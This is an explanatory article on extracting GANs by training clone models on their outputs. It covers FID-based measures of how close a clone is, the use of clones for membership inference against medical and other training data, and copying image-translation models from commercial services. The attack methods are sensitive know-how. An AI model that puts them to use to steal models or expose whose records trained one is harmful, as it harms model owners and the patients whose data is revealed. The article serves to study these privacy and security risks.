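# Model extraction of GANs and the use of a cloned model for membership inference

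## What is a GAN, and why would anyone copy one?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning model that makes new data resembling its training examples, such as photographs of people or chest scans of patients who do not exist. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design. Newer image generators exist, but GANs remain in use, notably in medical imaging. *Overview of the ImageCLEFmedical 2026 GANs task* (Andrei, Constantin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition built on lung scans from about 8,000 tuberculosis patients. A GAN produces synthetic scan slices, and entrants have to work out which real slices were used to train it.

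Synthetic scans are attractive because patients typically consent to the use of their data in their own care, not in research at large, and a synthetic scan seems to belong to no patient. But a GAN learns from real patients' data, and its outputs may carry traces of those patients. Someone who sees only the outputs can also train a second GAN on them, then examine that copy for signs that a particular record was in the original's training data.

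### The training game

A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator, G, takes a latent code z, a vector of random numbers, and turns it into a sample G(z). The numbers come from a simple fixed distribution p_z, normally a Gaussian. In one part of the tuberculosis competition, the generator turns a code of 128 numbers into an image of 256 by 256 pixels. The discriminator, D, takes a sample and estimates the probability that it came from the training data rather than the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

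Write p_r for the distribution of the training data and p_g for the distribution of the generator's outputs. The two networks play a game over a single quantity V:

min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E_{x∼p_r}[log D(x)] + E_{z∼p_z}[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here E stands for an average. The first term is high when the discriminator gives training records scores near 1, and the second is high when it gives generated samples scores near 0. Training adjusts D to raise V and G to lower it. G appears only in the second term, so the generator never receives a training record as input and learns about the data only through the discriminator.

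In practice, training alternates between the two networks. Each round draws a batch of latent codes and a batch of training records and moves the discriminator's parameters a small step in the direction that raises V. It then draws fresh latent codes and moves the generator's parameters a small step in the direction that lowers V. Training the discriminator to completion in every round would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, would cause overfitting. Early in training, the generated samples are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and log(1 − D(G(z))) becomes almost flat, so the generator receives little gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which keeps the same fixed point and makes the early gradients much stronger.

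For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator has a simple formula. At any point x the discriminator contributes p_r(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V, and an expression of the form a log y + b log(1 − y) peaks at y = a/(a + b). Hence:

D*(x) = p_r(x) / (p_r(x) + p_g(x))

The ideal score is 3/4 where training data are three times as dense as generated data, and 1/2 where the two are equally dense. An ideal discriminator therefore measures how the training data differ from the generator's output at each point. Substituting the formula for the ideal score into V gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p_r and p_g, a measure of difference that is zero only when two distributions are identical. So the generator does best by reproducing the training distribution exactly, and the ideal discriminator then returns 1/2 everywhere.

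In the main work on copying GANs, *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), and its conference version, *Stealing Machine Learning Models* (2021), Hu and Pang misprint the generated-sample term of the GAN objective as 1 − log D(G(z)) instead of log(1 − D(G(z))). Taken literally, the misprinted objective would make the best score 1 wherever p_r exceeds p_g and have it approach 0 wherever p_r is lower, so the score would show which density was higher but not by how much. Hu and Pang give the correct D* a few lines later, and they experiment on established GAN designs that have their own loss functions, so the error very probably affects only the exposition.

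A discriminator that returned 1/2 for every input would be useless to an attacker. Real training does not reach that point because the networks have limited capacity, the data are finite, and the discriminator processes the same training records repeatedly. It can learn to score those records higher than other records of the same kind.

Users almost never receive the discriminator, however. The generator can make samples without it once training ends, and *GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2020) notes that developers normally discard the discriminator instead of deploying it behind the interface that customers query. The only exception it gives is a developer who publishes the whole GAN, with source code, so that others can continue training it. *LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017) adds the case of a data breach that exposes both networks.

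### What a copy is for

Model extraction means using a model's outputs to build a copy meant to behave the same way. Tramèr, Zhang and Juels (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied it on commercial prediction services, some of which charged per query. Their attacker has black-box access, meaning they can use the model but can't see inside it, and starts with no knowledge of its parameters or training data.

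Tramèr and colleagues attacked models that return labels and confidence values for an input. A GAN returns only images, so the attacker has no labels or confidence values to imitate. Hu and Pang instead collect many images from the GAN under attack (the target model) and train a new GAN (the clone) on them. The clone is better the more closely the distribution of its outputs matches the target's. Researchers usually judge this by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures the distance between two sets of images using features from a pretrained network.

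An attacker cannot make an exact copy of a generator, with the same parameters, by querying it. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains why with a small example. If you multiply the incoming weights and bias of a ReLU neuron, a common type, by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, the network behaves exactly as before. Many different sets of parameters therefore produce the same behaviour, and queries cannot distinguish them. The argument concerns classifiers, but it also applies to any generator with such neurons.

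Jagielski and colleagues sort the motives for extraction into theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants the model itself because its owner has spent heavily on data, computing and skilled labour. A cloned GAN, however, makes only the kind of image that the target makes, so a copy of a bedroom generator makes only images of bedrooms. Hu and Pang overcome this limit by training the clone further on images of another kind, a practice known as transfer learning.

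Reconnaissance, or copying a model to prepare other attacks, is the motive that connects model extraction with privacy. An attacker who could see only the original model's outputs can inspect every parameter of a similar model and run white-box attacks on it, which use those parameters. Jagielski and colleagues name membership inference as one such follow-up attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) likewise describes model extraction as "often not an end goal but a step toward other attacks" in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Hu and Pang also mention further attacks with a stolen GAN, but leave them to future work.

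### What membership reveals

Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a given record was in a model's training set (a member) or not (a non-member). Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) set out the problem in this form for machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*.

The attacker already has the person's record, so the harm comes from what membership in the training data reveals beyond it. In a 2026 article by Ntumba for Imperial College London's news site, Ben Glocker of the college gives the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict how well a cancer immunotherapy will work. Suppose an insurer holds a man's blood results, which don't show whether he has cancer. If the insurer can establish that the model was trained on those results, it learns that he probably has cancer. A GAN trained to produce synthetic blood results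 for such patients would pose the same risk. Membership would reveal much less if the model were trained on the general population.

Membership inference depends on the model treating its training records differently from other records. The usual reason is overfitting, which means that the model performs better on its training records than on fresh records from the same population. Chen and colleagues call overfitting the major cause of successful membership inference because an overfitted model tends to memorise, or retain details peculiar to individual records. Shokri and colleagues describe overfitting as a common reason for the difference in behaviour but not the only one. A model can do well on fresh records and still have memorised a few unusual ones. NIST cites theoretical work by Vitaly Feldman in which some memorisation of training labels is necessary for near-optimal performance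 on new data.

A classifier returns a confidence value for any record the attacker submits, and unusually high confidence is a clue that the record was in the training data. A GAN's generator doesn't accept records or return scores, so the attacker has to construct a score some other way.

The owner of a GAN may also run the test before release to see how much the model reveals about its training data. Regulators and data owners may run it to check whether a developer has used data without permission. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the result could support a suspicion that a model was trained on personal data without an adequate legal basis.

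Membership inference can do little more than support a suspicion that a record was used in training. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, point out that an accuser needs to know the false positive rate, the chance that the test would have flagged the record even if the developer had never used it. Measuring that chance requires versions of the model trained without the record, but an outsider does not know what else was in the training set, and retraining a large model is prohibitively expensive. Calibrating the test on records newer than the model does not help either, because new records differ from old ones in ways unrelated to membership. Cost is less of an obstacle for a GAN small enough to retrain, but the outsider still does not know what else was in the training set.

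Zhang and colleagues think data owners who prepare in advance can soundly prove that a model trained on their data. A news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article and later check how the model ranks that number among the alternatives. If the model never trained on the number, the number has at most a k/N chance of ranking in the top k of N alternatives. They also accept proof based on watermarks in the data or on recovering substantial stretches of the data from the model.

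### Four levels of access

How an attacker can construct a score depends on which parts of the GAN are within reach. Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels:

| Access | What the attacker has | Typical situation |
|---|---|---|
| Sample-only | Generated samples, with no control over the latent codes | The owner releases a batch of synthetic data |
| Latent-code | Generated samples and the latent codes behind them | A service lets users steer the output, for instance to edit a face |
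| Generator | The generator's parameters | Researchers publish a trained generator with its code |
| Discriminator | The parameters of both networks | Developers publish the whole GAN for further training |

With samples alone, an attacker can only compare a record with those samples. With access to the latent codes, the attacker can search for the code whose output is closest to the record, and with the generator's parameters, they can use gradients to guide that search. With the discriminator, they can score any record directly. Attacks that use the generator's parameters or the discriminator are white-box attacks.

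Chen and colleagues call latent-code access "partial black-box". Hu and Pang use the same phrase for an attacker who can query the target and also holds some of its real training data. Such data can help at any of the four levels.

Most outsiders can only obtain samples from a GAN, while the most direct evidence of membership is in the discriminator, which they can't access. Hayes and colleagues proposed combining the two attacks to get around this. The attacker collects samples from the target and trains a clone on them, which gives the attacker full access to the clone's generator and discriminator. The attacker then runs the white-box attack on the clone and uses the results to infer whether each record was in the target's training data.

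The formula for the ideal discriminator shows how this could fail. The target's discriminator compares p_r with p_g. The clone trains on the target's outputs, so its discriminator compares p_g with the distribution of the clone's outputs, and p_r no longer appears in the formula. An attacker can therefore learn about a training record from the clone's discriminator only if that record affected the samples the target produced.

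## How is the closeness of a copy measured?

To score a copied classifier, you give it images from a labelled test set and count how many it labels correctly. You can also give the same images to the target and count how often the two models agree. Neither score works for a generator, because its input is a latent code and no particular image is the correct output for a code.

Comparing the clone's image with the target's image for the same code doesn't work either. Suppose the clone's output for each code z is the target's output for −z. A Gaussian code is as likely to be z as −z, so the two generators produce the same distribution of images, even though their outputs differ for almost every code. Training a clone only on samples doesn't push it to match the target's codes. It can still match how often each kind of image appears, so a measure of closeness has to compare large collections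 of images as wholes.

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Comparing pixels directly would be of little use, because shifting a face slightly to the left changes most of the pixels and almost nothing about the picture. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID, which compares features instead. They pass each image through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset, and keep the 2,048 numbers that its last pooling layer produces. For each collection they compute the mean of these feature vectors and their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Then:

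FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^{1/2})

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean feature vectors of the two collections, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices. The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two means. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the power ½ denotes a matrix square root. The first term grows as the means move apart, and the second grows as the covariances differ more.

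With a single feature, the covariance matrices are just variances. If two collections have means 1 apart and standard deviations of 2 and 1, their variances are 4 and 1. The first term of the FID is then 1² = 1, and the second is 4 + 1 − 2√(4 × 1) = (2 − 1)² = 1. The FID is their sum, 2.

The formula comes from the Fréchet distance, also called the Wasserstein-2 distance. Its square is the smallest average squared distance that the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. This distance is hard to compute in general but has the simple form above when both distributions are Gaussian, as Heusel and colleagues assume the features to be. To test FID, they damaged images with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and found that it rose steadily as the damage increased.

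They computed FID from all the training images and 50,000 generated ones, and Hu and Pang do the same. The formula in Hu and Pang's preprint lacks the square on the first term. This looks like a misprint, because the preprint and the published paper report the same clone distances.

### Two distances and their swapped names

A copied GAN involves three distributions: the training data p_r, the target's outputs p_g and the clone's outputs, written p̃_g. Two comparisons matter for the clone:

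- **Distance to the target** is FID(p̃_g, p_g).
- **Distance to the training data** is FID(p̃_g, p_r). The target has such a distance too, FID(p_g, p_r), which is the figure developers normally publish as a GAN's FID.

A clone's distance to its target is only loosely related to its distance to the training data. The square root of FID obeys the triangle inequality, which says that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two combined. Suppose the FID is 4 between the target and the training data, and 1 between the clone and the target. The square roots are 2 and 1, so the square root of the FID between the clone and the training data must lie between 1 and 3, and the FID itself between 1 and 9. The clone could therefore be much closer to the training data than the target is, or more than twice as far away.

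Hu and Pang call the two goals "fidelity extraction" and "accuracy extraction", but they exchanged the names between the two versions of their work:

| | Distance to the target | Distance to the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, January 2021 | accuracy | fidelity |
| Published paper, December 2021 | fidelity | accuracy |

Anyone who quotes a "fidelity" from this work therefore needs to check which version it came from. Fidelity and accuracy are both distances, so lower values are better. When Hu and Pang write that a clone's accuracy is higher than the target's, they mean that it is worse.

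The published version is closer to the established usage for classifiers. Jagielski and colleagues define a copy's accuracy as the probability that it gives the true label, and its fidelity as the probability that it gives the same label as the target, both over the distribution of inputs the attacker cares about. If the target labels a dog as a cat, a copy that does the same is faithful on that input but not accurate. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) uses both terms the same way. It also cites an experiment in which the copy's fidelity reached only 93.4%, even though the attacker had all the training data and the training settings.

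By analogy, a clone at distance zero from its target would reproduce the target's flaws, such as a shortage of some unusual type of face. The analogy is weaker for distance to the training data. A generator that replayed the target's training set would be at distance zero, whereas a classifier is normally tested on fresh records, so memorising its training set does not improve its accuracy.

To add to the confusion, researchers who evaluate image generators use "fidelity" in a third sense, for how realistic the individual images look.

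### Comparing the mix of images

FID gives one number and no hint of which images account for it. Hu and Pang therefore use a second measure as well. They take the Inception features of the training images and sort them into 30 groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts similar vectors together. The share of images in each group gives a rough profile of the training data. They then draw 50,000 images from the target and from each clone, work out the same kind of profile, and compare profiles by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

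JS(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/Mᵢ)

Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the shares of group i in the two collections, and Mᵢ is the average of Pᵢ and Qᵢ. The divergence ranges from zero to log 2 (about 0.69 with natural logarithms), which it reaches when the profiles have no group in common. With only two groups, split 50–50 in one collection and 75–25 in the other, the divergence is about 0.034.

The idea of comparing group shares comes from Richardson and Weiss. According to Borji's *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018), they form the groups from training images and then count the groups whose shares differ by more than sampling noise would explain. Hu and Pang write only that they put generated images through the same procedure as the training data. The comparison makes sense if they assigned generated images to the groups already formed from the training data, since clustering each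 collection separately would produce groups that don't correspond.

The profiles show which kinds of image a clone makes too often or too rarely, and Hu and Pang use them to explain why clones are farther from the training data than their targets are. Because the profiles and FID both use Inception features, the profiles can't independently confirm an FID result. They also ignore variety within a group, so a generator that made only 30 different images, one per group, could score perfectly by repeating each in the right proportion.

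### Choosing a checkpoint without the training data

A GAN can get worse with more training. Heusel and colleagues saw FID start to rise again in some of their models. Developers therefore save versions of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and choose among them afterwards.

An attacker has to choose a checkpoint of the clone without knowing its distance to the training data, because computing that distance requires the target's training set. The attacker can compute the clone's distance to the target from the target's samples, but should hold some back from training, since a clone that had memorised its training samples would seem closer to the target than it is. Hu and Pang trained most of their targets themselves, so they could compute both distances at every checkpoint. They report the distance to the training data at the checkpoint where the distance to the target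 is lowest, rather than the lowest distance to the training data, which a real attacker would have no way to select for.

This is the right way to report a realistic attack, but that checkpoint may not be the closest to the training data. In the example above, the clone's distance to the target was consistent with a distance to the training data anywhere from 1 to 9. An attacker who knows the target's published FID can work out such a range, but not where the clone falls within it.

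### Where FID goes wrong

Researchers have criticised FID for its features, its Gaussian assumption and its dependence on sample size. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) examined the features in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, which compared 41 image generators across four datasets. More than 1,000 paid participants gave about 207,000 judgements of whether individual images were real or generated. Except on CIFAR10, a simple dataset, neither FID nor any other common measure based on Inception features correlated strongly with how often a generator fooled people. Diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, were usually the most convincing, yet GANs often had the lower FID. When Stein and colleagues kept the Fréchet formula but took the features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a large and varied set of images, the results agreed much better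 with human judgement.

The mismatch came largely from comparing diffusion models with GANs, so it matters less when both the target and the clone are GANs. They also found that the regions that most influenced FID in photographs of faces were typically not part of the face, and that in images of bedrooms the influence was concentrated on a single object. This is a bigger problem for work on clones, because Hu and Pang's targets include GANs trained on faces and bedrooms. A low FID between two face generators is therefore weaker evidence that they make the same faces than it seems.

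The Gaussian assumption is also false. Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking FID* that Inception learns to separate 1,000 classes, so its features should form many clusters instead of one Gaussian cloud. Three statistical tests on 30,000 photographs confirmed that the features are not Gaussian. They also compared a two-dimensional Gaussian with a mixture of four Gaussians that was initially identical to it. As they moved the four components apart while keeping the overall mean and covariance fixed, the two distributions soon looked nothing alike, but the Fréchet distance between them stayed at zero. In a test with real images, human raters preferred a full image generator to a deliberately weakened version in 92.5% of comparisons, although the weakened version had the better (lower) FID, 18.42 against 21.40.

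In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) deliberately exploited the same weakness. Starting from random noise, Chen adjusted 512 images until the mean and covariance of their features matched those of real ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 held-out real photographs.

Real photographs can score as high as 58.6 against other real photographs when the samples are small. Calculating FID requires estimating a 2,048 by 2,048 covariance matrix, and with few images the estimation errors push the score up. In Chen's experiments on CIFAR images, two collections of real images scored 24.3 with 2,000 images each and 1.99 with 25,000 each. FID values are therefore comparable only at equal sample sizes, and sampling error may account for part of a very small distance, such as the value of about 1 that Hu and Pang report for their closest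 clone.

Jayasumana and colleagues propose a replacement called CMMD. It takes features from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with accompanying text, and compares them by the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are the features of two images drawn from one collection, y and y′ are the features of two images drawn from the other, and k is a similarity score that falls towards zero as two feature vectors move apart. The value is high when images resemble others in their own collection more than they resemble images in the other. The measure does not assume that the features follow a Gaussian distribution, and its estimate has no systematic error at small sample sizes.

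These criticisms have not displaced FID. *CADMA* (2026) still describes it as the dominant benchmark in image generation, but criticises both FID and CMMD for merging realism and variety into one number. Researchers now often report several measures together. For example, *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) reports FID, CMMD and the DINOv2 version of the Fréchet distance. In *MIND*, Berthet and colleagues (2026) propose a newer measure and report that, computed from 5,000 images, it correlates highly with FID computed from 50,000. Needing fewer images would help an attacker who has to pay for samples.

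### A population measure cannot detect a memorised record

Even with better features and formulas, all these measures describe a population of images rather than individual ones, which is their most important limit for privacy. Replacing one image in a collection of 50,000 moves the mean feature vector by only a fifty-thousandth of the difference between the old and new images' feature vectors. Two generators could therefore have almost the same FID even if one occasionally reproduced a particular patient's scan and the other never did.

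Memorisation can even improve the score. Meehan and colleagues (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, note that the usual tests reward a model that only slightly varies its training set. Bai and colleagues (2021), in *On Training Sample Memorization*, analysed a large competition in which models with better FID also made images closer to the training images, with a correlation above 0.95 across 500 legitimate entries. They acknowledge that some correlation is expected, because any good generator makes images that resemble its training data.

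Detecting memorisation requires comparing training records with similar records that were not used in training. Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, measured how closely a generator could reconstruct each kind. They found no detectable difference for ordinary GANs trained on 26,000 celebrity photographs, but a striking difference for generators of another type that learned to reproduce small sets of specific images.

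Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, work from a model's samples alone. If a generator has not memorised anything, its samples should be no closer to the training images than to unseen images from the same source. They measure the difference in closeness, then shuffle the labels "training" and "unseen" many times and check whether the difference under the true labels stands out from the shuffled results. Of the 29 generators they tested, four diffusion models with small training sets produced many near-copies. None of the 13 GANs and autoencoders (another kind of generator) produced any.

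When Majhi and Bagchi counted near-copies, they flagged the four diffusion models and none of the 24 generators that reproduced essentially nothing. When they instead counted how often a sample's nearest real image was a training image, they flagged the same four models and also seven of the 24, three of which were GANs or autoencoders. They do not treat those seven as mistakes, because an overfitted generator's samples can tend to be closer to its training images than to other real images without copying any of them. Membership inference could exploit this tendency, and a clone's FID would not reveal it.

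## How is a generator copied from its outputs alone?

An attacker copies a target GAN by training another GAN in the usual way, but on the target's generated images instead of real photographs. In Hu and Pang's procedure, the attacker collects these images by querying a service or downloading a batch released by the owner. The attacker then chooses a GAN design, which need not match the target's, and trains it on the images. The attacker saves checkpoints during training and keeps the one with the lowest distance to the target.

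Copying a classifier takes more planning because the attacker has to find inputs to send. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes attackers who use data from the target's own field and others who need only random data. Some methods create synthetic queries to extract as much information as possible. The attacker can also use the target's replies to choose later queries. Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Model Extraction Attacks in GAN-Based Image Translation via Domain Shift Mitigation* that copying a classifier amounts to finding its decision boundary, where the label changes. If a small change to an image alters the label or the confidence value, the boundary is probably close, and the attacker can send more queries there.

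Unlike a classifier's output, an image from a GAN gives no hint about what to query next, so the attacker draws latent codes at random. Extraction is otherwise easier, because the attacker needs no images to start with and can train on every output as is.

### Four pairings of target and clone

Hu and Pang tested the procedure with two GAN designs. PGGAN (Progressive GAN) starts with tiny images and adds layers for finer detail during training. SNGAN (Spectral Normalization GAN) limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change, which keeps training stable. The two also use different loss functions. Each design served as both target and clone, giving four pairings.

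The target models were trained on two public datasets, CelebA (202,599 celebrity faces) and LSUN-Church (126,277 church photographs), with all images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Each clone was trained on 50,000 images generated by its target. For comparison, the last column gives the target's distance to the training data.

| Target | Clone | Dataset | Clone's distance to the target | Clone's distance to the training data | Target's distance to the training data |
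|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN | PGGAN | CelebA | 1.02 | 4.93 | 3.40 |
| PGGAN | PGGAN | LSUN-Church | 1.68 | 8.28 | 5.88 |
| PGGAN | SNGAN | CelebA | 4.49 | 9.29 | 3.40 |
| PGGAN | SNGAN | LSUN-Church | 6.11 | 14.05 | 5.88 |
| SNGAN | PGGAN | CelebA | 1.39 | 9.57 | 7.60 |
| SNGAN | PGGAN | LSUN-Church | 2.21 | 14.56 | 12.72 |
| SNGAN | SNGAN | CelebA | 5.34 | 17.32 | 7.60 |
| SNGAN | SNGAN | LSUN-Church | 8.76 | 30.04 | 12.72 |

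A GAN seems to be easier to learn from than real photographs are. A PGGAN trained on all 202,599 real faces ended at a distance of 3.40 from them, while one trained on 50,000 PGGAN faces ended at 1.02 from its target. In every row, the clone used fewer images and came closer to its target than a GAN of the same design came to the real photographs. Hu and Pang expected this, reasoning that a trained generator is a much simpler function than whatever produces real photographs.

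The distances to the training data also show how much an attacker loses by not having the real photographs. An SNGAN trained on a PGGAN's faces ended at a distance of 9.29 from the real faces, compared with 7.60 for an SNGAN trained directly on the real faces. For churches, the distances were 14.05 and 12.72. So an attacker limited to SNGAN could get fairly close to what the full dataset would have given, provided the target was good. When the target was an SNGAN, the distances were much larger, at 17.32 for faces and 30.04 for churches.

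The clone's architecture mattered more than whether it matched the target's. Replacing an SNGAN clone with a PGGAN clone cut the distance to the target roughly fourfold for both targets and both datasets. When the target was an SNGAN face generator, the mismatched PGGAN clone reached a distance of 1.39, compared with 5.34 for the matched SNGAN clone. Hu and Pang call PGGAN copying PGGAN the attacker's best case and warn that results will be worse if the attacker's architecture and settings differ from the target's, but their results for the SNGAN targets suggest the opposite. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can apparently use the best one available.

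Hu and Pang attribute PGGAN's advantage to its being the stronger model, and they advise attackers to use a clone larger than the target. Two designs are too few to establish that size caused the advantage, because PGGAN and SNGAN also differ in training schedule, loss function and normalisation.

### How many samples, and at what price

Hu and Pang copied the PGGAN face generator using 10,000 to 90,000 samples to see how many images an attacker needs. Both clone designs got closer to the target as the number of samples grew, although their distance to the training data was levelling off by 90,000. Hu and Pang conclude that an owner who releases few images or limits queries is relatively safe.

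They estimate that 10,000 queries would cost $13.50 and 90,000 would cost $133.50, based on the price of Google's Cloud Vision service, which charged $1.50 per 1,000 images after a free first 1,000 each month. But Cloud Vision analyses images that customers send in and doesn't generate any. Mi and colleagues list prices of $0.0064 to $0.09 per image for services that return altered images. At those prices, 50,000 images would cost between $320 and $4,500, compared with $73.50 at Google's price. Images that the owner has already released cost nothing. None of these figures includes the computing needed to train the clone.

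### Guessing the latent distribution

Some services let the user supply the latent code. The attacker then has to guess which distribution to draw codes from, and a wrong guess could in principle skew the set of images. Hu and Pang tested a wrong guess on the PGGAN face generator, which expects Gaussian codes. They drew each number in the code uniformly from between −1 and 1 and trained clones on the resulting 50,000 images.

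Guessing the wrong distribution for the codes did not make the clones worse. The PGGAN clone's distance to the target was 0.98, against 1.02 with Gaussian codes, and the SNGAN clone's was 4.29, against 4.49. Distances to the training data also changed little. All four distances were slightly smaller with the wrong distribution, but Hu and Pang report only one figure for each setting.

A wrong guess about the latent distribution may have mattered unusually little for this target. A Gaussian latent code of 512 numbers has a typical length of √512, or about 22.6, compared with √(512/3), or about 13.1, for a uniform one. The official PGGAN implementation, on which Hu and Pang built their models, rescales every latent code to the same length before the generator uses it. This removes the main difference between the two kinds of code, because in so many dimensions their directions are distributed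 almost identically. A wrong guess might matter more for a generator that doesn't rescale its codes.

### Copying a larger model and reusing the copy

The targets so far were small models that Hu and Pang had trained themselves. For a harder test, they used an existing StyleGAN, a newer design, trained on just over three million bedroom photographs to produce 256 by 256 pixel images. They trained a PGGAN clone on 50,000 of its images, about one for every sixty photographs in StyleGAN's training set.

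The clone's distance to its target, StyleGAN, was 4.12. Its distance to the training data was 6.97, compared with 2.65 for StyleGAN itself. The clone matches its target less closely than the best copies of the face generators do, but StyleGAN is a stronger generator and its images have sixteen times as many pixels.

To test transfer learning, Hu and Pang used the clone's parameters as the starting point for two new GANs, and compared each with a PGGAN trained from scratch on the same images:

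| New subject | Training images | FID starting from the clone | FID from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchens | 50,000 | 7.59 | 8.83 |
| Classrooms | 168,103 | 16.47 | 20.34 |

Starting from the clone reduced the distances to the new photographs by 14% for kitchens and 19% for classrooms. The gain was greater for classrooms even though they had over three times as many images, and a head start might be expected to matter most when data are scarce. With one experiment per subject, it is hard to know whether the subject or the amount of data made the difference.

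The comparison leaves out a PGGAN trained on 50,000 of the public bedroom photographs, which an attacker could use as the starting point instead. It might do as well as the clone, or better. Hu and Pang's results therefore show that a stolen bedroom generator is a better start than random parameters, but not that it is better than a generator trained on public data. The case for theft is stronger when the target was trained on photographs that nobody else can get.

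### Models that turn one image into another

An image-translation GAN takes an image and returns an altered version, such as a photograph repainted in the style of Monet. A clone trained on the outputs alone could produce Monet-like pictures but could not repaint a particular photograph. *Good Artists Copy, Great Artists Steal* (Szyller, Duddu and colleagues, 2021) therefore trains the clone on pairs of images, each with an image sent to the target and the image that came back.

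The pairs can make the attacker's problem easier than the owner's was. Nobody has a large set of photographs together with Monet's own paintings of the same scenes, so the owner has to train on unmatched photographs and paintings. The usual method, CycleGAN, trains two GANs that translate in opposite directions and requires that an image translated one way and then back closely match the original. The attacker has the target's output for every photograph, and so can use Pix2Pix, a simpler method that learns directly from pairs, without needing any of Monet's paintings.

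Szyller and colleagues copied a Monet model this way with 14,034 photographs, and a model that turns selfies into anime characters with 162,770. The anime model's architecture and training data were those of a public web service, but they trained their own version as the target because the service's terms forbade reverse engineering. They then measured FID on two sets of test photographs for each task:

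| Task | Test photographs | Clone to target | Target to real examples of the style | Clone to real examples of the style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | From the target's own dataset | 42.86 | 58.05 | 61.62 |
| Monet | Separate landscapes | 15.38 | 49.59 | 53.99 |
| Anime | From the target's own dataset | 106.63 | 69.02 | 108.68 |
| Anime | Separate faces | 19.67 | 56.06 | 69.42 |

The Monet clone's outputs are nearly as close to real Monets as its target's are. The anime clone is less convincing. Its outputs have an FID of 106.63 to the target's, though this overstates the difference because it was computed from only 100 selfies, and FID runs high on so few images. But sample size alone can't explain the clone's weaker results, because the target's outputs for the same 100 selfies were much closer to real anime faces.

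Szyller and colleagues also asked 125 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well images from the target and the clone captured the style. For anime, the average ratings were practically the same, 3.11 for the target and 3.08 for the clone. For Monet, they were 3.20 and 2.91, a statistically significant difference but within the margin the researchers had set for treating the two models as equivalent.

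With these models, unlike GANs that start from a latent code, one can feed the same image to target and clone and compare the two results pixel by pixel. A common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / RMSE)

PSNR measures how closely two images match. It rises as the root-mean-square difference (RMSE) between their corresponding pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, falls. Szyller and colleagues report PSNR for a third task, enlarging low-resolution photographs fourfold. The clone's PSNR against the target was 24.74 on one test set and 20.64 on the other, which corresponds to RMSEs of about 15 and 24. The clone does the same job as the target but is not an exact replica. It had only 2,650 training photographs and was still improving when it had used them all, whereas the Monet clone had stopped improving at three quarters of its data and the anime clone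 at half.

An attacker's photographs will usually differ from those the target was trained on, and the target may handle them badly. For example, it might fail to put stripes on an unfamiliar kind of horse, and the clone would then learn to copy that error. Mi and colleagues try to stop the clone from fitting such errors too closely. They penalise differences in fine detail between the clone's outputs and the target's, and they steer training towards parameters that can change slightly without doing much harm. In a horse-to-zebra task, their clone's distance from the target was 57.87, compared with 75.65 for the method of Szyller and colleagues, and their method beat the older one with about half as many queries. For photographs repainted in the style of Van Gogh, the distance fell only from 59.83 to 59.09.

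Mi and colleagues also copied three functions of two commercial services, Imglarger and Baidu AI Cloud, using 2,000 images for each function. At the prices they list, the queries cost $180 per function at Imglarger and at most about $123 at Baidu. The FID between the copies and their targets ranged from 51.67 to 64.65. They call the services extremely vulnerable, but they calculated FID from only 150 or 200 test images, too few to give a reliable measure of how good the copies are. Their method still beat the older one on all three functions.

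Some image-to-image models can be copied from far fewer examples. Spingarn and Michaeli (2024), in *Imitating the Functionality of Image-to-Image Models Using a Single Example*, copied commercial and academic models for microscope images from one input-output pair each, taken from a company's website or a published paper. They trained a new network to minimise the squared difference between its output and the published one. On held-out images, the PSNR between the copy's output and the target's was always above 31.

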